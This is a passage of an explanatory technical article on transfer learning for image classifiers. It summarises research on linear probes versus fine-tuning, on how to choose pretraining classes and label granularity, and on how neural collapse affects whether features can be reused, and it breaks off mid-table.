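A linear probe learns $w = 1$ and gets every input right, including those where $x_2$ is not 0. Fine-tuning changes $w$ and $b_1$ together, but it never changes $b_2$, because $x_2$ is 0 throughout training. With very small steps, $w^2 - b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $-1$. Training stops when $wb_1 = 1$, at $b_1 \approx 1.27$ and $w \approx 0.79$. The network is now right on all the labelled examples but multiplies $x_2$ by 0.79 instead of 1, because fine-tuning distorted a perfect feature to make up for a poor initial head.

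Fitting the head first avoids this. If training starts at $w = 1$, the error is already zero, so training changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested this two-step method on ten pairs of datasets whose test images differed from the labelled ones. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Test images | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the labelled images (average of 6 datasets) | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
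| Different kind (average of 10 datasets) | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| Photos, clip art and paintings, after training on sketches | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Other types of the same animals, such as brown bears after black bears | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10.1, collected to resemble the labelled images | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Measurements of the features support the explanation. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of image by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. Starting from a fitted head reduced these shifts to 0.0011 and 0.0009. Stopping the fine-tuning early did not solve the problem, even when Kumar and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to choose the stopping point. Average accuracy was 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probes chosen in the same way.

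These training sets had at least 20,000 images, so the table is not direct evidence about few-shot tasks, but the same mechanism applies to them. With very few labelled images, even ordinary test images differ from all the labelled ones in many directions. Fine-tuning leaves the features in those directions unchanged, while the head adapts to the features that did change. Kumar and colleagues, citing a comparison by Kornblith and colleagues, report that fine-tuning does better than linear probes on every dataset by about 30 examples per class.

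With fewer than 30 examples, whether frozen features or fine-tuning works better depends on the features and the training recipe. On mini-ImageNet, Tian and colleagues' frozen features beat the network that Dhillon and colleagues fine-tuned on the labelled images, with both one and five examples per class.

*Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* (2026) reports that a fully fine-tuned OpenCLIP network scored 3 to 8 points below a linear probe when both were trained on a small set selected from CIFAR-100-LT, a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes. The experiment used only one fine-tuning recipe, fixed in advance and with a new head, so a better recipe might have narrowed the gap.

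*Now We Know?* (2026) compares frozen and fine-tuned versions of two pretrained networks for satellite images, TerraMind and THOR. Fine-tuning raised TerraMind's score on a flood-mapping dataset by only 0.8 points. It raised THOR's score by 2 to 5 points in most tests, but lowered it on the flood dataset when THOR divided each image into coarse patches. The paper suggests that with so few patches, the network has too little spatial detail to adapt well.

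Specialised tasks can still require fine-tuning. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* lists outlining tumours and detecting rare diseases as tasks that often need it. Rare diseases are difficult because labelled examples are scarce and the features are likely to be a poor fit.

With fewer than about ten labelled examples per class, training a simple head on frozen features is safer. With more than about 30, fine-tuning usually works better, and fitting the head first helps keep fine-tuning from distorting the features.

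### How many features to keep

The number of features $p$ also affects how many labelled examples a task needs. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified version of feature reuse in *Optimal Representation Size*. Pretraining uses principal component analysis to find the $p$ directions in which unlabelled inputs vary most. A user then fits a linear predictor to those $p$ features using $N$ labelled examples. The model predicts a number instead of a class, so it applies to classification only by analogy.

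Too few features omit directions that the task needs. But when the number of features $p$ exceeds the number of labelled examples $N$, the examples can determine the fit along only $N$ of the $p$ directions. With 25 examples and 2,048 features, that is 1.2% of the directions, so the fit misses most of the useful information unless that information lies along the directions in which inputs vary most.

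Label noise adds the most error when the number of features $p$ is close to the number of labelled examples $N$. In the model, the prediction error includes the label noise multiplied by about $p/(N-p)$ when $p$ is below $N$, and by about $N/(p-N)$ when $p$ is above $N$. With 100 examples, the multiplier is 0.11 at 10 features, 9 at 90, 10 at 110 and 0.11 again at 1,000. These multipliers apply to a head fitted without a penalty on large weights.

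The best $p$ then depends on how much data each stage has:

- With little pretraining data and few labelled examples, keep all the features, because pretraining cannot yet tell which directions matter.
- With plenty of pretraining data and few labelled examples, keep only a few.
- With many labelled examples, keep nearly all of them, because the user has enough data to fit them.

Noisier labels favour fewer features. A task that depends on directions in which the inputs vary little favours more.

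Njaradi and colleagues tested these predictions on Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different stages of pretraining. They kept the top $p$ directions of each model's features and fitted linear probes to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. With 2,000 labelled sentences, copies with longer pretraining did best with fewer features. With larger labelled sets, accuracy kept rising with $p$. With only about 100 sentences, the best $p$ was high again, which they attribute to a weak match between the task and the main directions in the features. So the advice to keep few features when labels are scarce failed at the size closest to few-shot learning. Choosing $p$ by validation accuracy matched or beat using all the features, but it requires spare labelled examples.

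Theorem 4.1 gives a similar result for classification. Suppose we add 512 features to the earlier two-class example, each as noisy as the existing ones but with the same average for both classes. The directional CDNV doesn't change, but the total spread doubles, which makes the class centres harder to estimate. This matters less with more examples: the guaranteed maximum error rises from 4.2% to 11.6% for $n = 100$, but only from 0.6% to 1.3% for $n = 1{,}000$.

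A person who pretrains a feature map for unknown tasks still has reason to keep $p$ large, because the user can discard features later.

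## Is it better to pretrain on more classes or on more examples of each?

The person who pretrains $f$ also decides which images to collect and how to label them. They can enlarge a source task by adding images of its existing classes or by adding new classes, or they can label the same images more finely, such as by splitting "dog" into breeds.

In the theory of Galanti and colleagues, more images per class can't make up for too few classes, because only additional classes give information about classes not seen in pretraining. But their bound is too loose to show how many classes a fixed number of images should be split across.

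### Dividing a fixed number of images

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Trade-off of Intra-/Inter-class Diversity for Supervised Pre-training*, worked out what the best division should look like. They assume, as Galanti and colleagues do, that the source classes are random draws from a population. Write $T = lm$ for the total number of source images. Their bound on the target error has the form

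$$\frac{A}{\sqrt m} + \frac{B}{\sqrt l} + \frac{C}{\sqrt T} + D,$$

where $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ depend on the population and the target task but not on $l$ or $m$. If $T$ is fixed, then $m = T/l$, and the first term becomes $A\sqrt{l/T}$. This grows with the number of classes while the second term shrinks, and the sum is smallest at

$$l = \frac{B}{A}\sqrt T, \qquad m = \frac{A}{B}\sqrt T.$$

The best ratio of classes to images per class is the same at every dataset size, so a small trial can reveal it. With four times as many images, for example, the best plan is to double both the number of classes and the number of images in each.

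Zhang and colleagues found that, for a given number of pretraining images, an intermediate number of classes gave the lowest error on other datasets. They trained 18-layer residual networks on random subsets of ImageNet with 1,000 to 100,000 images and 2 to 1,000 classes, then fitted linear probes for six target datasets. They estimated the best ratio of classes to images per class from subsets of only 5,000 images and used it to choose the number of classes for a subset of 50,000.

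| Target dataset | Error with 1,000 source classes (%) | Predicted best number of classes | Error with that number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 29.2 | 190 | 26.3 |
| Aircraft types | 77.8 | 168 | 76.2 |
| Flowers | 34.1 | 296 | 32.6 |
| Indoor scenes | 57.5 | 163 | 53.0 |
| Human actions | 62.5 | 134 | 57.3 |
| Dog breeds | 65.0 | 158 | 60.2 |

The average gain was 3.4 points, but it fell to 1.8 points with 100,000 images. The exact number of classes mattered little near the optimum. With 100,000 images, the error on dog breeds was 53.2% for 233 classes, 52.2% for 392, and 52.0% for 500.

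If the square-root rule held up to ImageNet's 1.28 million images, the six predicted class counts would range from roughly 680 to 1,500. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would then be about right for its full size and too many for small subsets. Zhang and colleagues did not test datasets larger than 100,000 images.

An earlier study, *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* (Huh, Agrawal and Efros, 2016), found that for a fixed number of images, the split between more classes and more examples of each hardly matters. It pretrained AlexNet, a network design from 2012, and fine-tuned it to detect objects, recognise actions and classify scenes. With 250,000 pretraining images, 250 classes of 1,000 images gave a detection score of 54.8 out of 100, and 1,000 classes of 250 images gave 52.5. On scenes, more classes did better, with 46.7% against 45.7%. The total number of images had a larger effect.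 Cutting it from 500,000 to 125,000 lowered the detection score by about 7 points with either division.

Sbai, Couprie and Aubry (2020), in *Impact of base dataset design on few-shot image classification*, froze the features, tested them on few-shot tasks, and found that the split between classes and examples had a strong effect. The best split usually had only about 60 images per class. For 38,400 images, the size of mini-ImageNet's training set, that means 640 classes rather than mini-ImageNet's 64. Sbai and colleagues suspect that the change from one dataset to another in Huh and colleagues' 2016 experiments outweighed the differences between the features. Huh and colleagues had suggested that a test with little or no fine-tuning might be more revealing.

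In tests with 50,000 images, Zhang and colleagues got the best results with about 170 to 370 images per class, several times more than Sbai and colleagues recommend. The studies used different target tasks and different pools of source classes, and both change the optimum in the formula above.

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, fine-tuned networks to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, then tested them on cameras not used in training. They measured how much better a network did on the new cameras than its accuracy on the familiar ones would predict. With the total fixed at 60,000 pretraining images, using four times as many classes or four times as many images per class made no difference to this measure. The total number of pretraining images mattered most.

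More recent work finds that adding classes along with their images helps, but doesn't separate the two effects. In *All You Need to Know About Training Image Retrieval Models*, Berton, Musgrave and Masone (2025) fine-tuned DINOv2 to find images of the same class, using 12 different losses, and tested it on classes absent from training. Removing training classes and their images lowered accuracy in much the same way for every loss.

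### Labelling the same images more finely

Relabelling gives a cleaner test of the labels because the images stay the same. Huh and colleagues merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 127 broad ones using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree. Pretraining on the broad classes lowered the detection score from 58.3 to 55.5 and scene accuracy from 52.2% to 48.7%. Networks without pretraining scored 41.3 on detection and 35.7% on scenes, so the broad classes gave about four-fifths of the benefit of the full 1,000.

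The 127-class network could also tell apart many of the finer classes it had no labels for in training. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy on these classes was only about 15% lower than that of a network trained on the fine labels. Training with coarse labels therefore need not erase the differences within a class the way it did in the extreme teapot example, where $f$ sent every teapot to the same point.

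Fine-grained labels mattered more in a larger experiment with a newer network. In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) pretrained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k with labels from different levels of the WordNet tree, then fine-tuned it on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Number of labels in pretraining | 38 | 160 | 519 | 2,281 | 5,995 | 21,843 |
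|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning (%) | 72.8 | 75.5 | 77.5 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 82.5 |

The same network trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet reached 77.9%. ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images, but pretraining on it with 519 or fewer classes gave no improvement.

Hong and colleagues explain the benefit with a model in which a typical image contains both common clues that mark an animal as a dog and rarer clues that mark it as a particular breed. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs can reach a very low loss using the common clues, but it then fails on hard images that lack them, such as a dog facing away from the camera with only its spotted coat visible. Training with breed labels forces the network to learn the coat, so it can recognise the hard image as a dog too. They prove that a two-layer network's error on hard images stays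 above a fixed level with coarse labels, however long it trains, but goes to zero with fine labels. The proof assumes that the training set contains no hard images, which exaggerates the effect.

Labels can also be too fine. In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues used iNaturalist 2021, a collection of photographs of living things labeled by biological classification. The target task was to sort the images into 11 broad groups. As the pretraining labels became finer, the error on this task first fell and then rose. It was very high when every photograph had its own label. The researchers suggest that the only differences left to learn in that case are accidental details of each picture.

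The labels also have to reflect distinctions that matter for the target task. Labels assigned at random gave the worst results. Hong and colleagues also made labels by clustering the images' features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images with captions. Clustering within each of the 11 groups gave much lower error than clustering the whole collection, which could put images from different groups under the same label. With more than roughly a hundred labels, the biological classification did better than both clustering methods.

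Zhang and colleagues found that relabelling removes their trade-off. When they clustered a fixed set of images into more and more classes, the target error tended to keep falling, because adding classes did not require removing images.

### A hundred classes that add little

Extra classes help less if they resemble one another. Zhao, Chen and Du (2022), in *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training*, prove a bound that depends on how varied the source classes are. They assume that the same feature map is best for both the source and target tasks, and examine how closely source training approaches it.

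An error in the features raises the source loss only if it changes the scores, which the head computes from its weight vectors. If every weight vector is nearly perpendicular to some direction in feature space, the network can get the features wrong along that direction with almost no increase in the source loss. A target head that depends on that direction will then make mistakes.

The condition is that the weight vectors point in enough different directions to cover the whole feature space. Measure each vector $w_c$ relative to one reference class, whose own vector is then zero. Coverage is the smallest eigenvalue $\tilde\nu$ of the matrix

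$$\sum_{c} w_c w_c^\top.$$

$\tilde\nu$ is the sum of the weight vectors' squared components along the direction they cover least. The main term of the bound is proportional to $l/\tilde\nu$ and shrinks as the number of source images grows.

Suppose a network has two features, the reference class is "car", and 100 other classes are nearly identical breeds of dog. Half the breeds have the weight vector $(1, 0.01)$ and half have $(1, -0.01)$. Over the 100 breeds, the squared weights sum to 100 for the first feature but only $100 \times 0.01^2 = 0.01$ for the second. The table compares this source task with others.

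| Source classes besides the reference | $l$ | $\tilde\nu$ | $l/\tilde\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 near-duplicates | 101 | 0.01 | 10,100 |
| The 100 near-duplicates and one with weights (0, 1) | 102 | 1.01 | 101 |
| 100 with weights of length 1, spread evenly around a circle | 101 | 50 | 2 |

The two distinct classes cover the second feature a hundred times better than the 100 breeds do, so adding one class that differs along that feature improves that coverage more than all the breeds together. When the classes are varied, $\tilde\nu$ grows in proportion to $l$, and the bound doesn't get worse as the number of classes rises.

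Inspecting a trained network isn't enough to check the condition, because the condition concerns the best head on the ideal features. In a collapsed network, the trained head's weight vectors spread evenly whatever the classes are, so the head may look diverse even when the classes are near-duplicates.

The condition also requires more classes than features. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features but only 999 weight vectors besides the reference. These can't span the feature space, so $\tilde\nu$ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee, although the features transfer well. Zhao, Chen and Du developed the theorem for language models that learn to fill in missing words. These models have 768 to 2,048 features and choose among about 30,000 word pieces, which are the classes.

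### Related classes or many classes

When the target task is narrow, a few closely related source classes can be as useful as thousands of others. Sbai and colleagues tested frozen features on 5-way 5-shot tasks with new bird species. They drew their general source classes from the full ImageNet collection, excluding the 296 classes that contained the images most similar to the test birds.

| Source classes | Source images | 4-layer network (%) | ResNet-10 (%) | WRN-28-10 (%) |
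|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 other bird species | 5,885 | 80.7 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
| 64 random general classes | 38,400 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| 5,704 general classes | 6.8 million | 66.8 | 82.2 | 90.9 |

The bird species supplied less than a thousandth as many images as the 5,704 general classes. Pretraining on the bird species nearly matched pretraining on the general classes with the largest network and beat it by 7 and 14 points with the smaller ones.

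Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, offer an explanation using a two-layer network after one step of training. With two source classes, the step adds a component to the features that depends on an input $x$ only through $\beta \cdot x$, where $\beta$ points from the average input of one class to that of the other. Suppose $\beta = (1, 0)$. Two new classes centred at $(0.8, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 0)$ fall on opposite sides, and training pushes their features apart. If the classes are instead centred at $(0.8, 0.5)$ and $(0.8, -0.5)$, both centres have the same value of $\beta \cdot x$, so training does nothing to separate them. Source classes that differ in ways irrelevant to the target task add vectors $\beta$ that don't help separate the target classes.

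They then trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on cars, birds, shop products or clothes, and measured how often an image's nearest neighbour among the test images belonged to the same new class. In 29 of 32 comparisons, results were better when the source and test classes came from the same domain. Adding all the ImageNet classes to the source task was not clearly better than adding only the related ones, such as ImageNet's vehicles for the car task.

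Adding unrelated classes may even reduce accuracy. Huh and colleagues divided ImageNet into 522 classes, mostly of objects, and 478 classes, mostly of living things. A network trained on one group classified that group better than a network trained on all 1,000 classes with only its last layer refitted. When they divided the classes at random, so that both groups contained breeds of dog, the extra classes helped.

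Pretraining on images similar to those in the target task doesn't always give better results. Ramanujan and colleagues compared pretraining on ImageNet's roughly 400 animal classes with pretraining on its 600 object classes, using about 600,000 images for each group. Pretraining on the animal classes gave slightly higher scores at identifying wild animals but no more robustness to new cameras. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) found that pretraining on ImageNet worked better than pretraining on Snapshot Serengeti, whose wildlife photographs are much closer to the test images. The paper attributes this to ImageNet being larger and more varied.

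Someone who doesn't know the target task can't choose classes related to it, but covering many subjects takes far more images. In the bird results, the general network needed over a thousand times as many images to match one trained on 100 bird species. But training on the full general collection, with 6,000 classes, raised 5-shot accuracy on mini-ImageNet to 96.9%, compared with 79.0% for the same network trained on mini-ImageNet's own 64 source classes.

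## Why can a better source classifier have less reusable features?

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, found that training methods that cluster features more tightly by class make them less reusable, the opposite of what we would expect if this clustering were what made features reusable. They trained one network design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with nine objectives. They tuned each objective on held-out ImageNet images, trained eight copies with it from different starting points, froze the features and fitted linear probes for eight other datasets.

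### Nine objectives for one network

The baseline was ordinary cross-entropy. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1 and shares the rest among all classes. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero at each training step. Three other methods apply extra weight decay to the head, penalize large scores, or rescale the scores to a fixed length. Cosine softmax scores a class by the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and that class's weight vector. Squared error trains the scores to match fixed target numbers.

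Kornblith and colleagues also measured class separation on the ImageNet training images. They divided the average cosine distance between two images of the same class by the average distance between any two images, and subtracted the result from one. Higher values mean tighter clusters, and the value is 1 when every class has fully collapsed.

| Objective | ImageNet (%) | Class separation | Food, frozen (%) | Cars, frozen (%) | Pets, frozen (%) | Average after fine-tuning (%) |
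|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.43 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.46 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Rescaled scores | 77.8 | 0.52 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
| Extra weight decay on head | 77.7 | 0.57 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Penalty on scores | 77.7 | 0.60 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
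| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Of the training objectives compared, cross-entropy gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best frozen features on most of the other datasets. Cosine softmax was 0.9 points more accurate than cross-entropy on ImageNet, but its frozen features were 23.6 points less accurate for classifying car models. Cross-entropy features were still better on cars with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which reached 28.9% accuracy with them, 19.0% with cosine softmax features and 9.1% with squared error features. Objectives that separated the classes more tended to have lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93).

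The nine objectives differ in many ways besides class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature within one of them, cosine softmax. This objective divides the cosine between the feature vector and each class's weight vector by the temperature. With 1,000 classes, the loss becomes small once the correct class's score leads the others by about 10. At a temperature of 0.01, a cosine lead of 0.1 is enough. At 0.08, the lead must be 0.8, so the feature vector must point almost straight along its class's weight vector. A higher temperature therefore forces each class's features into a tighter cluster.

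| Temperature | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class separation | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet (%) | 74.9 | 77.0 | 77.6 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| Cars, frozen (%) | 62.9 | 58.5 | 45.1 | 33.3 | 25.7 |
| Flowers, frozen (%) | 93.6 | 91.2 | 82.2 | 72.7 | 63.2 |

The network with the lowest ImageNet accuracy had the best features for cars. From 0.04 upwards, ImageNet accuracy stayed the same while accuracy on cars fell by 19 points. This drop is the paper's best evidence that tighter source clusters make features less reusable, because the networks compared are equally accurate on ImageNet.

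Tight clusters did help with the source classes. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the heads and fitted new ones for the same 1,000 classes, using 40 images per class that the networks had not trained on, the cross-entropy features did worst and the more separated features did much better. Slightly more separation also helped slightly on the pets dataset, which fits this pattern because 25 of its 37 breeds are ImageNet classes. Just translating an ImageNet classifier's predictions into breeds gives 71.2% accuracy there. Kornblith and colleagues describe the more separated features as overfitted to the pretraining classes rather than to the pretraining images.

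### Only the last layers differ

Fine-tuning removed almost all the differences. The averages then ranged from 85.1% to 86.4%, and no objective was significantly better than cross-entropy. The largest remaining gap was on photographs of scenes, where cosine softmax reached 56.9% and cross-entropy 63.4%.

Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer, using a measure of how similarly two layers arrange the same images. The networks were much alike until about the last third of their layers, where they differed. At the end of the network, 92.8% of the features were non-zero for a typical image after cross-entropy training, compared with under 25% after training with cosine softmax, squared error or rescaled scores. Fine-tuning changes the late layers a great deal, so it can undo the effects of the training objective on them. A user with five labelled images per class has good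 reason to keep $f$ frozen, and so can't undo those effects by fine-tuning.

The paper notes that its experiments cover only networks and datasets of moderate size, and only pretraining with class labels. A larger source task with more detailed labels might weaken the trade-off. It would also share more classes with later tasks, and tight clusters could then be an advantage.

### When the only label is "dog"

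The trade-off comes from what the loss rewards. Suppose ImageNet's 120 dog breeds shared the single label "dog". Under full neural collapse, images of all the breeds would map to the same point in feature space, as in the teapot example. Any head trained on those features to identify the breed would then give the same answer for every dog, which would be right for 0.8% of the images if the breeds were equally common.

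In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran group the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into "animals" and "objects", five in each group. If a classifier trained on these two groups maps every new image to one of two points, a head trained on its features can predict only one class for each point, so its accuracy on the original ten classes can't exceed 20%.

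Partial collapse is more complicated because a linear head can magnify small differences. For example, two equally common dog breeds might have averages 1 apart, with a spread of 0.25 within each breed, while the cat and dog averages are 10 apart. Further training could then tighten the dog cluster in one of two ways.

| | Before | Everything inside the dog cluster shrinks tenfold | Breed averages move ten times closer, variation within a breed only halves |
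|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between breed averages | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Spread within a breed | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.0625 |
| Spread of all dogs | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| Source CDNV, dogs relative to cats | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.00065 |
| Target CDNV, one breed relative to the other | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |

If the distances between breeds and between photographs of the same breed both shrink tenfold, a head with weights ten times larger separates the breeds as well as before, although a penalty on large weights makes that head harder to find. If the distances between breeds shrink faster, the difference between breeds is lost in the variation between photographs. The source clusters are much tighter either way, so the source CDNV can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

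In practice, networks trained on coarse labels usually keep much of the finer structure. The network that Huh and colleagues trained on 127 broad ImageNet classes could still tell apart many of the original 1,000. But Kornblith and colleagues' results on cars show that networks can still lose a lot of this structure, because ImageNet's car classes are far broader than those in the car dataset.

### Experiments on collapse itself

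Hui and colleagues tested their example by training an 18-layer residual network to separate animals from objects, using 20,000 images from eight CIFAR-10 classes. They saved copies at different points during training, then fine-tuned each copy on 10,000 other images labelled with the eight original classes. The copies with tighter clusters on the source training images reached lower accuracy. The same pattern appeared in a small network that learned to separate odd from even digits and then had to identify all ten digits.

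These experiments are weak evidence on their own. The saved copies with the tightest clusters had also trained for longest, so another effect of long training could explain the worse transfer. The digit experiment used 500 images for fine-tuning and only 100 for testing, so a single test image changes the accuracy by one percentage point. Hui and colleagues report only fine-tuned results because linear probes did much worse. Their results still suggest that fine-tuning doesn't always make up for less reusable features, at least when the source task has only two classes.

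Their other main result, that new images of the source classes do not collapse, held beyond CIFAR-10. They say a training method produces collapse on new images only if, for a fixed number of training images, the spread of new images within each class goes to zero as training continues. The spread did not go to zero for any combination they tried of five image datasets and several network designs. When they raised the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the clusters of new images became tighter and those of the training images looser. The 20% limit therefore describes a state networks don't reach in practice, and a later head can use the variation that remains among new images.

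Hui and colleagues conclude that neural collapse mainly reflects how a network fits its training set. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites evidence that networks trained on random labels also collapse. The norm term in Galanti and colleagues' theorem already allows for this case.

### Extra layers that absorb the collapse

Since collapse is strongest at the end of the network, features from an earlier layer may transfer better. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained VGG17, a network without shortcut connections, on 100 ImageNet classes. They then measured the collapse at each layer and fitted probes to its features on other datasets. Layers with more collapse tended to transfer worse, with a correlation of −0.60. The layers also differ in depth, width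 and the kind of pattern they respond to, so this correlation can't show that collapse is the cause.

Another approach is to deliberately add a small network, called a projection head or projector, between $f$ and the classification head during pretraining, then discard both the projector and the head. The projector's output has to cluster tightly for the loss to fall, but its input, the output of $f$, only has to contain enough information for the projector to produce those clusters. So $f$ can keep the difference between poodles and beagles even if the projector discards it.

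In *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this by training 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-100 and fitting linear heads to the frozen features for CIFAR-10. They measured collapse with a ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between class averages. The ratio accounts for direction and is smaller when the clusters are tighter. The supervised contrastive loss in the table pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart.

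| Training on CIFAR-100 | Collapse measure on source images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, no projector | 0.001 | 54.0 |
| Cross-entropy, no projector | 0.771 | 71.2 |
| Supervised contrastive loss, linear projector | 0.792 | 69.9 |
| Supervised contrastive loss, two-layer projector | 2.991 | 79.5 |

Replacing the projector's single linear layer with two layers and a non-linear step between them added almost ten points with the same loss. A linear projector apparently absorbed little of the collapse. In further runs with a 50-layer network, projectors also left the features less collapsed and more transferable with cross-entropy or squared-error loss. The benefit levelled off at three layers.

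Harun and colleagues went further by making the projector collapse and discouraging collapse in $f$. Their projector has two layers whose weights they keep fixed in the simplex arrangement. To spread out the features from $f$, they add a penalty that grows as each image's features get closer to those of its nearest neighbour in the same training batch. They also replace batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using the other images in the batch, with group normalisation, which uses only the image itself. The table gives the average error of probes on eight other datasets.

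| Network | Ordinary training (%) | New method, features from $f$ (%) | New method, features from the projector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 49.5 | 41.9 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4 | 47.7 | 63.1 |
| Small vision transformer | 52.7 | 52.6 | 63.5 |

The last two columns show that using the output of the projector instead of the output of $f$, in the same network, raised the error by 11 to 25 points. On the source classes, the complete VGG17 had an error of 12.6%, about the same as the ordinary network's 12.2%. The collapsed projector output was still useful for recognising images that belong to none of the source classes. With a threshold that accepts 95% of images from the source classes, the ordinary VGG17 wrongly accepted 94.9% of other images, and the new one wrongly accepted 65.1%.

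The method transferred much better than ordinary training only for VGG17, and most of that gain depended on the change of normalisation. With batch normalisation and the rest of the method unchanged, the transfer error was 52.0%, slightly worse than with ordinary training. Removing only the penalty on close neighbours gave a transfer error of 44.6%. Replacing the fixed projector with a trainable one lowered the transfer error to 39.4%, but raised the error on the source classes from 12.6% to 15.1%.

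Less collapse in $f$ does not always mean better transfer. When Harun and colleagues fixed the weights of the classification head as well as those of the projector, the features from $f$ became less collapsed, with a measure of 3.8 instead of 2.2, but the transfer error rose to 57.4%.

The clearest evidence that the penalty improves transfer comes from a smaller experiment without a projector, in which Harun and colleagues trained VGG17 on ten ImageNet classes and changed only the strength of the penalty. Going from no penalty to the strongest one cut the average transfer error from 77.8% to 65.0% but raised the source error from 9.2% to 12.8%. Kornblith and colleagues found the same tradeoff between source accuracy and reusable features when they changed the temperature.

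### Clustering on the source classes and on the target classes

The objection so far concerns source collapse, which is how tightly the pretraining classes cluster in feature space. Performance on a new task depends on target collapse, which is how tightly that task's own classes cluster in the same space. Li and colleagues measured both.

To study target collapse, they trained 50-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with five levels of data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips) and five strengths of adversarial training, which adds small disturbances designed to mislead the network. They froze each network, measured how tightly its features clustered the CIFAR-10 classes, and fitted linear heads for CIFAR-10, aircraft types, textures and pets. Networks with tighter CIFAR-10 clusters were more accurate on all four, and the relation was nearly linear. Tighter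 clustering of the target classes also went with better performance in published ImageNet networks of several designs and in networks tested on few-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS.

The relation also held within single networks. In a 34-layer residual network and a vision transformer, the layers with the tightest CIFAR-10 clusters gave the best CIFAR-10 accuracy. Practitioners can therefore choose a layer for a new task without spare validation images by measuring how tightly the labelled target images cluster at each layer and using the layer with the tightest clusters.

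Among the networks trained on CIFAR-100, those with looser source clusters transferred better to CIFAR-10 until the collapse measure, which rises as clusters loosen, reached about 1.0. Beyond that point, looser clusters went with worse transfer. In another set of experiments, accuracy was still rising when the measure passed 2.0, so the best degree of collapse varies between experiments.

Li and colleagues suggest that the measure mixes two properties. It rises when features vary more within a class, which can help a later task, but also when the classes overlap, which hurts it. An untrained network has a very high value because its features vary a lot within each class and barely separate the classes, yet it transfers badly. Training must therefore separate the classes to some extent before further collapse can hurt transfer.

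Kornblith and colleagues showed that tightening the source clusters more than source accuracy requires makes frozen features worse for other classes. Li and colleagues showed that features do well on a new task when they cluster that task's classes, and Galanti and colleagues' explanation depends on this. The two findings are compatible because the dog cluster can tighten while the breeds inside it become harder to separate, which explains much of the conflicting evidence. Galanti and colleagues' own experiments had already suggested this, since the networks with the tightest source clusters had the loosest target clusters.

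The evidence on target collapse is more useful as a diagnostic than as an explanation. Features that separate the target classes into tight clusters will almost inevitably suit a linear head, so the correlation doesn't show what in pretraining produced those clusters. Li and colleagues report that the relation was weaker for networks trained on CIFAR-100 when they measured both clusters and accuracy on a single dataset other than CIFAR-10.

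Target collapse can also be misleading after $f$ has been trained on the target images. Li and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method that changes one middle layer and feeds its output directly to the head, along with the usual features. The table compares this method with a linear probe and full fine-tuning for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with collapse measured on the target training images.

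| Target dataset | | Linear probe | One layer fine-tuned | Everything fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
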